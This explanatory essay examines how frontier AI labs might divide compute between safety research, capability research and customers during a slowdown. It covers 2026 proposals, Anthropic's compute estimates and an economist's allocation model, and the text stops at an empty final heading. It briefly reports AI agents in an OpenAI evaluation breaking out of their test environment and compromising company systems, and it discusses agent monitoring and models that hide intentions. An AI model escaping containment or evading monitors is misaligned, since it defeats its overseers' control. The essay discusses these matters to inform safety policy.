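# Allocating Scarce Compute Between Safety and Capabilities During an AI Slowdown

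## What is compute, and what would a slowdown leave to be divided?

Compute is the computing capacity that AI runs on: specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, an hour of work by one graphics processing unit, the type of chip that trains and runs most AI models. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, have a lot of compute but still have to ration it among their teams and products. If they slow down, by choice or because a government makes them, chips that would have trained the next model become available for other uses. Somebody then has to decide whether to use the chips to answer customers' questions, make models safer, strengthen society's defences or keep making models more capable, but more slowly.

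### Rival uses of the same chips

Capability research makes models more capable. It includes the big training runs, the many smaller experiments that precede them, and the generation of training data, in which models attempt problems and developers feed the best attempts back into training. Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside it) and evaluation (testing what it can do and how it behaves). Some of this work needs hardly any compute. But *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, points out that some safety agendas need large amounts, either in advance for experiments or while a model is running, to monitor it better.

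External inference means running existing models for people outside the company, whether or not they pay, and it brings in revenue. Safeguard classifiers are models that run alongside it, checking requests and answers and blocking those that appear to help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. They use chips that could serve more customers, but a company without good classifiers may not be able to release its best model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Defensive work uses AI to protect society against misuse or attack, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers find them. Some compute is also kept idle as a reserve for surges in demand, broken hardware or an emergency.

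A chip-hour can go to any of these uses because they all rely on much the same arithmetic, mostly multiplying large arrays of numbers. A chip answering a customer's question could instead be testing a model for deception. Large training runs are a partial exception because they need thousands of chips with very fast links between them, and chips that a company bought to serve customers may lack those links. But a training cluster can serve customers or run safety experiments without much trouble, and a slowdown mainly moves chips from training to those uses.

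Compute is also easier for governments to control than algorithms or talent. Researchers can change employers, and an algorithm fits in a file or in a researcher's head, so a government has no comparable way to withhold an idea once it is out. A large stock of chips fills buildings and draws power that a utility can meter. Only a few firms can make the chips, and a government can withhold shipments of them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, sees significant leverage here because frontier research, training and inference all depend on compute from one very specific supply chain.

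GPU-hours are still an imperfect measure, because the amount of useful work a GPU does in an hour changes. The AI Futures Project expects engineers to keep finding more efficient ways to run models even while all frontier training is stopped, so the same chips would do more useful work each month. Counting chips is also much easier than establishing what they were used for.

### What each kind of slowdown leaves

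A slowdown, or pacing, is a deliberate reduction in how fast companies develop more capable models. A pause is a slowdown in which frontier capability research stops for a time. The rule that produces a slowdown also determines how much compute anyone has left to allocate, and some rules leave none. People often overlook this and argue about slowdowns and pauses as if only the speed mattered.

The simplest rule that the AI Futures Project considers would require companies to spend all their compute on external inference. An auditor would have little to dispute, since any training at all would be a violation. But safety research would also get no compute, and any chips that customers do not need would sit idle. The group offers the rule as a stopgap. It would like to add an allowance for safety research, but hesitates because outsiders would struggle to tell safety research from capability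 research. Companies could also partly get around the rule by generating training data before it starts and using the data when it ends.

A shutdown of most AI chips would leave little compute for anyone, including customers. Theoretical work on alignment could continue because it needs few chips, but most experiments on current models would stop. Carlsmith worries that the most extreme forms of restraint neglect the alignment research that restraint is supposed to make time for. How much that matters depends on how much researchers can still learn from existing models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". As Anthropic's chief executive, he has strong reasons to want his models running, but anyone who shares his view of the science should consider the loss of those experiments a serious drawback of a shutdown.

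An allocation problem arises when a rule restricts capability research but lets other uses of compute continue. A capability cap is the largest fraction of compute that may go to capability research, and a minimum safety share is the smallest fraction that must go to safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, that companies devote at least 70% of all their compute to external inference and at least 25% to safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. Together, these minimums cap capability research at 5%. A company with a million GPU-hours a day would have to use at least 700,000 for serving customers and 250,000 for safety research, leaving at most 50,000 for making models more capable. The percentages don't determine which safety projects get the 250,000 hours.

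A capability cap or a safety share alone does less than it seems to. With only the cap, a company could use every freed chip to serve paying customers, so safety research would gain time but no compute. With only the safety share, the company could meet it by taking chips from customers or buying more, and keep training at the old rate.

Some proposals ration models instead of chips. Under one from the AI Futures Project, companies could use AI for AI research and development only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic has adopted a far milder rule. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though safety and security staff may use it, Parekh reports. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines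 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A waiting period leaves the division of chips entirely to the company, but while it lasts, it allocates the best model to safety researchers and not to capabilities researchers.

A government could also cap risk and let each company decide how to stay under the cap. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors with employee-level access. A company might then spend heavily on monitoring, or switch to slower but safer designs, to lower its assessed risk. The group considers this the best regime if the assessors do their job well, but warns that companies would pressure them to judge company systems harmless.

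A developer can also slow down by delaying a training run. Anthropic has postponed pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are now following. The postponement presumably also frees a great many chips, but Parekh's list of the company's measures includes no figure for them.

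### How the question became practical in 2026

Calls for a pause go back at least to an open letter of 2023. Amodei thinks they made little sense then, because nobody had a good plan for using the extra time. Models at that time could not act coherently as agents or do much to deceive anyone, so studying them would have revealed little about dangerous ones. If he is right that this has changed, there is now work to do during a slowdown, and much of it needs chips.

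In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or temporarily pause frontier development together (Quartz, 2026). On 9 July the AI Futures Project published a much more detailed plan, *AI 2040: Plan A* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. All AI research also becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

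By 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the count later reached 1,171. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It does not ask for those tools to be used yet. The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

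In July, AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation broke out of their isolated test environment and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement-learning training, in which a model learns from rewards, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Mink recounts this in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, alongside Pachocki's essay "An Alien Mind", published on 6 September. Pachocki argued that labs have not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards. As Mink complains, he gave no numerical trigger for a pause, no duration and no worked-out means of enforcement.

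Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" six days later. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab with nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. His company, Anthropic, immediately committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and observed that Anthropic was then winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

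On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). On 30 November Amodei proposed principles for federal legislation and announced the 14-day wait and the postponed training run. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was close to speechless at how little this was and compared it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

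As of early December 2026, no law or treaty requires any frontier lab to slow its model development. Anthropic's own steps are experiments it can drop, and the legislation Amodei proposes is only an outline. This could change, because *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports growing calls in Washington for new restrictions.

People still disagree about whether anyone should slow down at all. The case for slowing is that safety work takes time. Carlsmith argues that if developers cannot make each generation of AI safe before they build the next, they will eventually fail, and the failure could kill everyone. Amodei adds that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that even an extra year or two for alignment could greatly reduce the danger. The case against is that delay postpones medical and economic benefits, that a country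 that slows may lose its lead to an authoritarian rival, and that any authority strong enough to restrain everyone concentrates power dangerously. Amodei cites the first two objections in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls an outright stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. The worry about rivals is probably the hardest to answer, but Carlsmith shows that it is weaker than it looks. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence, 60% if a rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival races, racing makes sense because it lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. If the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so holding back can be the better choice even without an enforcement mechanism, though this argument fails if the rival does not believe in the danger.

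### Why compare compute with telescopes?

Scientists have had to divide scarce time on shared equipment for decades. A large telescope has only so many clear nights in a year, a particle accelerator or supercomputer has only so many hours of operation, and researchers regularly ask for more time than there is. Selling the time to the highest bidder would favour rich users over good science, and an administrator without training in the field cannot judge whether a survey of distant galaxies deserves a night more than a search for planets does. So these facilities ask panels of experts to choose. A lab under a capability cap or a minimum safety share would similarly have to divide a fixed pool of GPU-hours among several groups. Only specialists could judge the value of each use, and many of them would work for the company that owns the chips.

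## How much compute does safety research get now, and could it use more?

Anthropic is the only frontier lab that has published an estimate of how much compute its safety research gets. It put the figure at about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) between 13 and 20 July 2026. Anthropic released the estimate in September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside figures on how much of its research AI performs and how well it oversees its AI agents. Anthropic tracks compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D, as Wheatley reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

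### What the 6% includes

The 6% is a share of research compute. Chips that were answering customers' questions that week don't enter the calculation at all.

Anthropic calls the estimate conservative. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company left out its safeguard classifiers and any work that improves both safety and capability. Both omissions lower the figure, but outsiders can't tell by how much. The mixed category could be large, since training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. Still, leaving mixed work out is probably the right convention if the figure is to support a rule. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would also rather count harmless work as capability research than classify work that speeds up AI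 as something else.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's own best-effort labels, and because it covers about a week, it is sensitive to whatever else was running. Suppose safety teams use 6 of every 100 research chips while one large training run uses 40. If the run ends and those 40 chips go to customers, safety's share of research compute rises from 6% to 10% without any extra safety experiments. Outsiders would learn much more from a figure for a whole year.

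A 6% share of compute may understate the share of effort that goes into safety because, as Anthropic points out, safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Someone who spends a month reading transcripts for signs of deception uses almost no chips, while a colleague who starts a training run may use thousands. A lab could have a quarter of its researchers on safety and still report a single-digit share of compute for safety.

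### Why the share of all compute is smaller

Safety research's share of all compute is its share of research compute multiplied by research's share of all compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example in which capability research takes 64% of a company's compute, other research 4%, customers 19%, safeguard classifiers 4% and idle chips 7%. Research as a whole takes 68%. If all the other research is safety research, it gets 4% of all compute and 4/68 of research compute, or 5.9%, which is very close to Anthropic's estimate.

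Anthropic's accounts suggest that the example is realistic. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites the company's registration statement, which a firm files before selling shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. If all of that had been research, 6% of research compute would be 4.4% of all compute (0.06 × 0.73). Some of it was presumably for free users, internal tools and idle machines, which would make the share smaller. The accounts also measure dollars rather than GPU-hours and cover six months rather than one week, so 4% is reasonable only as a working figure.

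OpenAI seems to have divided its compute in a similar way in 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute that year, of which about $5 billion, or 71%, went to R&D. Most of the R&D compute was for experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models. There is no public estimate of how much of it was for safety.

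Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates each company's total compute as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Anthropic probably had over a million. These estimates are tentative, and they leave out chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run the two companies' models for their own cloud customers. Including those chips might raise each total by roughly 25%, which would reduce a 4% safety share to 3.2%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether that capacity should count, since the developer earns only part of the revenue. A law setting a minimum safety share would have to specify whether to count it, because a company could otherwise choose the total that made its percentage look better.

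Four per cent of a million H100s is 40,000, which is a lot of compute by the standards of almost any other field. Anthropic's stock of chips had grown by July, so its safety teams may well have had more than that.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published a comparable figure for the share of their compute that goes to safety. For Google and Meta, outsiders cannot even establish the total, because the companies' chips also serve cloud customers and recommend videos and advertisements. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's AI compute. The companies don't routinely report how much compute went into each model either. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) argues that the companies already know this number and could publish it right away.

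People have used proxies to estimate how much compute safety research gets. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke counted what three companies had published and found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic, but warned that the count gives a minor blog post the same weight as a major project. Publication counts also can't measure compute, since a theoretical paper may need none. Regular audited reports like those Lifland proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) would replace this guesswork.

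### What companies have promised

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. It pledged this work 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

The pledge covered only compute OpenAI had already secured, so it became a smaller share of the company's total as OpenAI bought more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is 20,000, which is 1.2% of the 1.7 million it had two years later. OpenAI may also have counted chips it had ordered but not yet received. Even if that tripled the base, the pledge would have been about 3.5% of the company's compute by the end of 2025. Many people wrongly remember it as a promise of a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, including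 chips acquired later.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have delivered even that much. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never came close to getting 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. OpenAI has not published figures that would contradict these accounts, though people who leave a company in frustration may exaggerate. The pledge had no yearly schedule and no outside check, so the public learned of the shortfall only because staff talked to a reporter.

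In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and many other researchers called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. These budgets include salaries, so a company could meet much of the target by hiring people who need little compute. "Ethical use" also covers more than safety research as defined here. If Anthropic applied the one-third rule to its research compute, safety's share would have to rise from 6% to 33%, about a 5.5-fold increase. With research at 68% of all compute, safety would then get 23% of the total.

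The AI Futures Project's example of giving safety research 25% of all compute would change research far more, though it sounds similar. Customers would get at least 70% of compute, leaving at most 30% for all research, and safety's 25% would be at least 83% of that.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 doesn't change any of these numbers. A company could honour its terms on internal controls, audits and board oversight whether it gives safety research 1% or 30% of its compute. The audits might eventually make it easier to check how much compute goes to safety, if the auditors look at how companies use their chips.

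### What could safety researchers do with more chips?

A pledge of compute helps only if researchers have good uses for it. Leike's complaint is direct evidence that one large team had such uses in 2024. Anthropic's registration statement, which Gan quotes, is less direct evidence. In it, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that serves research, model development, customers and internal use, and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. So a safety team at Anthropic competes for chips with everyone else in the company. The most useful number would be how many GPU-hours safety teams request but don't get, which no frontier lab publishes.

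Training experiments can use almost any amount of compute, depending on their scale. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. In practice, an H100 performs perhaps 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour. Suppose a researcher trains an existing 100-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens to test whether a certain kind of training data makes it more deceptive. That takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or a little over 400 GPU-hours. The 40,000 chips estimated above could run more than 2,000 such experiments a day, far more than any safety team could design or interpret.

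But some questions concern pretraining itself. Researchers might want to remove every description of deceptive AI from the training text, retrain the model from scratch, and see whether it behaves better. The largest models of 2025 took around 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Repeating one such run would take about 350 million GPU-hours, which is a year on all 40,000 chips or ten weeks on five times as many. Researchers usually run such experiments on much smaller models and hope the results carry over. So a lab at today's safety share has plenty of compute for small experiments but almost none for experiments that require full-scale training runs.

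Interpretability can also take a lot of compute when researchers try to cover a whole model. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split a model's internal activity into pieces that people can try to understand. Building it took about 15% as much compute as training the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, one of the models it covers. At the same ratio, building a collection for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy the 40,000 chips for nearly eight weeks, and researchers would have to build another for the next model. The ratio may not hold at that size, but researchers could clearly use more compute by studying more of the model in finer detail.

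Monitoring, which counts as safety research under some definitions, grows with the amount of AI in use. IT之家 reports that one of Anthropic's systems checks its AI agents' actions before they happen, and that in August 2026 it blocked about one in every 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews finished work and picks out around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. More chips would let stronger models read more transcripts more carefully, but people would still have to decide what the worrying ones mean, and staff read only about 50 of those 100,000 each week.

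Automated alignment research could raise safety research's demand for compute the most. AI agents propose ideas, write code, run experiments and learn from the results, so the supply of researchers depends partly on the supply of chips. In a trial reported by a team at Anthropic in April 2026, nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a small-scale version of people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability, compared with 23% for human researchers, at a cost of about $18,000.

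That result is striking, but it is not yet a strong argument for giving safety research many times more compute. The problem suited agents because a computer could score every attempt, and most alignment questions can't be scored this way. The agents' best method also brought no significant improvement when the team tried it on a production model. $18,000 buys only several thousand GPU-hours, so the choice of a good problem limited this project, not the number of chips.

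Automation in general is advancing fast, though. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on Claude's own ratings and covers all of Anthropic's AI R&D. It is not clear whether AI speeds up safety teams as much as capability teams. If it does, safety teams will get more done with the same staff, and compute will limit them more often.

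Much of the remaining work depends on people and ideas. Researchers have to define what it would mean for a model to be aligned, work out which failures would be catastrophic, and decide what evidence would show that a model isn't behaving well only because it suspects a test. Ten times as many GPUs would not fix a badly designed honesty test. Experienced people are also scarce, although Anthropic's transfers from capability teams show that a company can find more of them quickly if it is willing to slow other work.

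### How much faster would the research go?

A simple formula gives a feel for the numbers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where labour can come from people or AI. Each input helps less when the other stays fixed, because researchers without compute can't test their ideas and compute without researchers has nothing worth running.

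If the formula held for safety research, three times the compute with the same staff would make progress 1.6 times as fast, and 4.7 times the compute would double the pace. For Anthropic, that doubling would mean raising safety's share of research compute from 6% to 28%. Five times the compute and twice the staff would triple the pace, so a lab would gain more from moving both than from moving either alone.

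METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for AI R&D as a whole to go twice as fast. The formula gives almost the same speedup (3.5^0.55 is 1.99). This is weak support for the formula, because both it and METR's guess are judgements about AI R&D in general, and neither comes from data on safety teams. The exponent on compute should be much lower than 0.45 for theoretical work and may be higher for interpretability at scale.

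In another version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) show how their invented company might divide its compute after a slowdown. Capability research falls from 64% to 19%. Research that doesn't advance capabilities rises from 4% to 11%, and safeguard classifiers also rise to 11%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share grows from 19% to 51%. The split is only an example, but it shows a fairly modest expansion of safety research even though Larsen and Dean want a drastic cut in capability research.

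A threefold increase in safety compute at a lab like Anthropic seems easy to justify. Researchers could use it for larger training experiments and broader interpretability work that they already know how to do. A tenfold increase would be harder to use well today. Unless automated research starts to succeed on problems that lack an automatic score, much of the extra compute would probably go to experiments that nobody had thought about carefully.

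Researchers outside the labs have very little compute. The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025, offered its grant holders up to £5 million in cloud computing credits between them. At around $3 per GPU-hour, that buys a little over two million hours, or what 40,000 chips provide in less than two and a half days. Nobody seems to have measured how many good outside projects fail for lack of compute. But a small fraction of one lab's safety compute would multiply what these researchers have, and they are less likely than the lab's own staff to have a stake in what they find. More chips wouldn't be enough for some of them, because the most relevant experiments need access to a frontier model's internals, which its owner may refuse.

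### Does alignment research need stronger models?

The most serious objection to moving compute from capabilities to safety is that alignment research might stall without new models to study. Critics of a pause point to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on and so worked mostly on theory and toy problems. The critics think little of this work was useful for the language models that followed. They expect a pause to bring back those conditions, with researchers coming to treat plausible theories as settled because no experiment can refute them.

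The most important safety failures may appear only in models capable enough to plan over long periods, recognise tests and hide their intentions. A method that makes today's models honest may fail on such a model, and researchers would not find out until they had one. On this view, extra compute for studying existing models soon adds little, and safety research has to include some capability research.

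The usual reply is that researchers are nowhere near finished studying the models they have, and Amodei's "gold mine" remark is its best-known version. The comparison with the years before 2020 also looks much weaker now. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, and researchers still can't reliably say why a given model does such things or whether training has removed the tendency or only concealed it. They could work on both questions for a long time without a new model. If they did run out of work, developers could start training again and would have lost some time, but a lab that builds the next model too early may not be able to correct the mistake.

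Anthropic has called for an option to slow or pause AI development. One stated purpose, in a report that The Decoder quotes, is to let alignment research keep up. That makes sense only if alignment research can make progress while capabilities stand still or advance slowly.

Part of the disagreement is over how much safety research depends on time rather than compute. In Gan's model of how to divide compute, slowing capability research helps more, and extra safety compute helps less, if much safety progress comes without dedicated compute, as people take time to think and to learn from models already in use. A lab could double its safety compute and still fail if the next model arrives before anyone understands the results.

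The objection is strongest against a long, complete pause, when the newest model might be five years old and researchers would be studying systems that nobody planned to build again. It matters little if a 4% share is tripled while capability research continues more slowly, because developers would still release new models. Estimates of how long existing models would remain useful are guesses, mostly by people who work for companies that gain from one answer or the other. If safety teams returned chips they had requested because they had run out of worthwhile experiments, that would suggest the objection was right.

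## How large should the safety share be, and which use should give it up?

The proposed figures for the safety share are judgements, and most of them come from the AI Futures Project. Nobody has derived a figure from evidence about how much safety research the world needs.

### The proposals so far

The AI Futures Project would phase in its August 2026 minimums of 70% for external inference and 25% for safety research. The safety minimum would start at about 5% of all compute, low enough to do little harm if a company effectively spent all of it on capabilities. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until the work produced safety progress without much capability progress, and only then raise the minimum to 25%. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. Anthropic's safety research already seems to get around 4% of the company's compute,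 so the first stage would mainly test the rule there.

The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, when companies would rather lay off all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing would do much good today, but all want pilots now and suggest that the most useful pilot would be a minimum safety share of 5–20%.

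In November, Dean and Larsen proposed capping capability research at 15% of all compute. The cap covers any work that advances capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, as well as customer conversations that the company later trains on. Their published illustration of a company after the change uses a 20% cap, so the 15% proposal would move about five more percentage points of compute than the table shows.

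| Use of all compute | Dean and Larsen, before | Dean and Larsen, after (20% cap) | AI Futures Project minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | at least 70% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% | not specified |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% | at most 5% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% | at least 25% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | not specified |

The two plans differ much more on safety than on capabilities. Dean and Larsen would make safety a bigger part of a much smaller research programme. Under the AI Futures minimums, a frontier lab would become a company that mainly sells access to its models, with safety research as a secondary activity.

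Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. They think that is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

A percentage cap also limits capability work less as companies buy more chips. Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. If a lab's stock of chips grew that fast and it cut capability work from 66% of its compute to 15%, then about 13 months later it would have as many chips on capabilities as before the cut. It would still be behind where it would have been without the cap, but anyone who wants research compute to stay low has to also cap GPU-hours or keep lowering the percentage.

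*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes tying the safety share to a capability level. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and one forecast puts AI that beats top experts at nearly everything at about 210. The 25% figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. The analogy is weak because builders of nuclear plants are paying for protections they already know how to build. ptd also calls 25% obviously not enough. Tying the share to a capability level is a better idea than the figure itself, since a company may agree more readily to a large safety share later than to a small one today.

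### A model of the choice

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to work out whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. The model covers the takeoff period, from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period, which takes 18 months for a lab at full speed.

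The lab divides its compute into three shares:

x + s + i = 1

Capability research gets a share x of all compute, safety research gets s, and inference for customers gets i. At full speed, these shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The total stock of compute, K, doubles every six months, so a use with a constant share gets more compute each month.

Capability rises at the rate

φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here xK is the compute used for capability research, and ε is how strongly progress responds to it. Gan sets ε at ½, so a lab with a quarter of the research compute progresses half as fast. φ(F) is how productive research is when the lab's best model has capability F. It rises tenfold over the period, because better models do better research.

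Suppose a regulator halves the research share, from 50% to 25%. At any given capability level and date, the lab now moves at 1/√2 of its former pace, or 71%. If its stock of chips were constant, it would need √2 times as long and finish in month 25.5. But the stock is growing, and with ε at ½, research capacity doubles every 12 months. On a convenient scale, a full-speed lab has done 2^(t/12) − 1 units of research by month t, so it needs 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 units to finish. The slowed lab finishes when

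0.71 × (2^(t/12) − 1) = 1.83

which happens at month 22.1. Halving capability research buys only about four months. φ(F) drops out of the calculation because both labs pass through the same capability levels on the way.

By the same method, Dean and Larsen's cut from 66% to 15% gives a delay of just over nine months, not far from their own estimate of a year. The AI Futures minimums give about twelve months if 5% for capability research has the effect of 10%. The group makes that assumption to account for capability progress from safety research.

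Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S. Its speed depends on the safety share:

y(s) = ½ + ½√(s/s₀)

where s₀ is the starting share of 5%. The first ½ is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what staff find out by studying models already in use. The rest needs compute, with diminishing returns. If the lab raises its safety share to 10%, y is ½ + ½√2 = 1.21, so it learns about a fifth faster. At 25%, y is ½ + ½√5 = 1.62, so five times the compute makes learning 62% faster. More than half of that gain comes from the first ten points, since at 15% the lab already learns 37% faster.

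The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, defined here as people irreversibly losing control of AI. One part of it builds up while a lab operates a dangerous model, and the other comes from each step to a stronger model. Safety knowledge, S, multiplies both parts by e^(−S), so the hazard at a given capability and pace halves whenever S grows by 0.69. With Gan's numbers, each halving takes about eight months at a 5% safety share, just under seven at 10%, and five at 25%.

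Slowing down therefore gives the lab more time to build up safety knowledge before each new capability arrives, but the lab also spends longer running each dangerous model. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge matters far more. The extra time running dangerous models would matter more if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes.

### Customers or capability research?

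Gan's regulator works within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. No capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted.

If customers give up all the extra compute for safety at a constant rate, their share falls from 45% to 35.2% and safety's rises from 5% to 14.8%. Capability research keeps its 50%, and nothing is delayed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%.

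Taking the next percentage point of safety compute from capability research removes 25% more hazard than taking it from customers, because it gives knowledge more time to accumulate. It also delays the end of the takeoff period, and any gain to customers at that point, by about three days. In the model, capability research stops when the period ends, which frees its chips. If all of them can serve customers, the customers' share jumps to 95%. Customers then lose a lot from the delay, so taking the point from them removes about a third more hazard per unit of lost service. If none of the chips can serve customers, their share stays at 45% and they lose little from the delay, so taking the point from research removes about a third more hazard by the same measure. The two sources break even at a customer share of 63.5% after the takeoff period. The next point should come from customers if their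 share will be higher than that, and from research if it will be lower.

A lab whose AI had just surpassed the best human experts would probably use that AI to build a better one rather than stop capability research. Customers would then get far less than 95% of the compute, which favours taking the safety share from research. Danger would probably continue too, but Gan finds that this raises the threshold to 66.2% at most.

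Other assumptions can settle the answer whatever customers receive afterwards:

| Change to Gan's baseline | Threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 35% | 46.6% | Customers |
| Progress is proportional to research compute (ε = 1) | 41.1% | Customers |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116% | Capability research |
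| Extra services lose value to customers much faster | 239.9% | Capability research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |

Each percentage point of compute taken from customers hurts them more than the last. Once they are down to 22%, Gan finds that taking the next point from research does less harm, even if customers would get 95% later.

The starting share of research is the easiest of these to check, and the model's answer changes at 64%. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company has exactly that share. Anthropic's may well be higher, since at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. The model also treats delay mainly as a harm to customers and leaves out the reasons people want a slowdown, such as giving governments time to reach an agreement. On balance, capability research should supply most of the extra safety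 compute, at least at a lab that spends its compute the way Anthropic does.

### When to spend it

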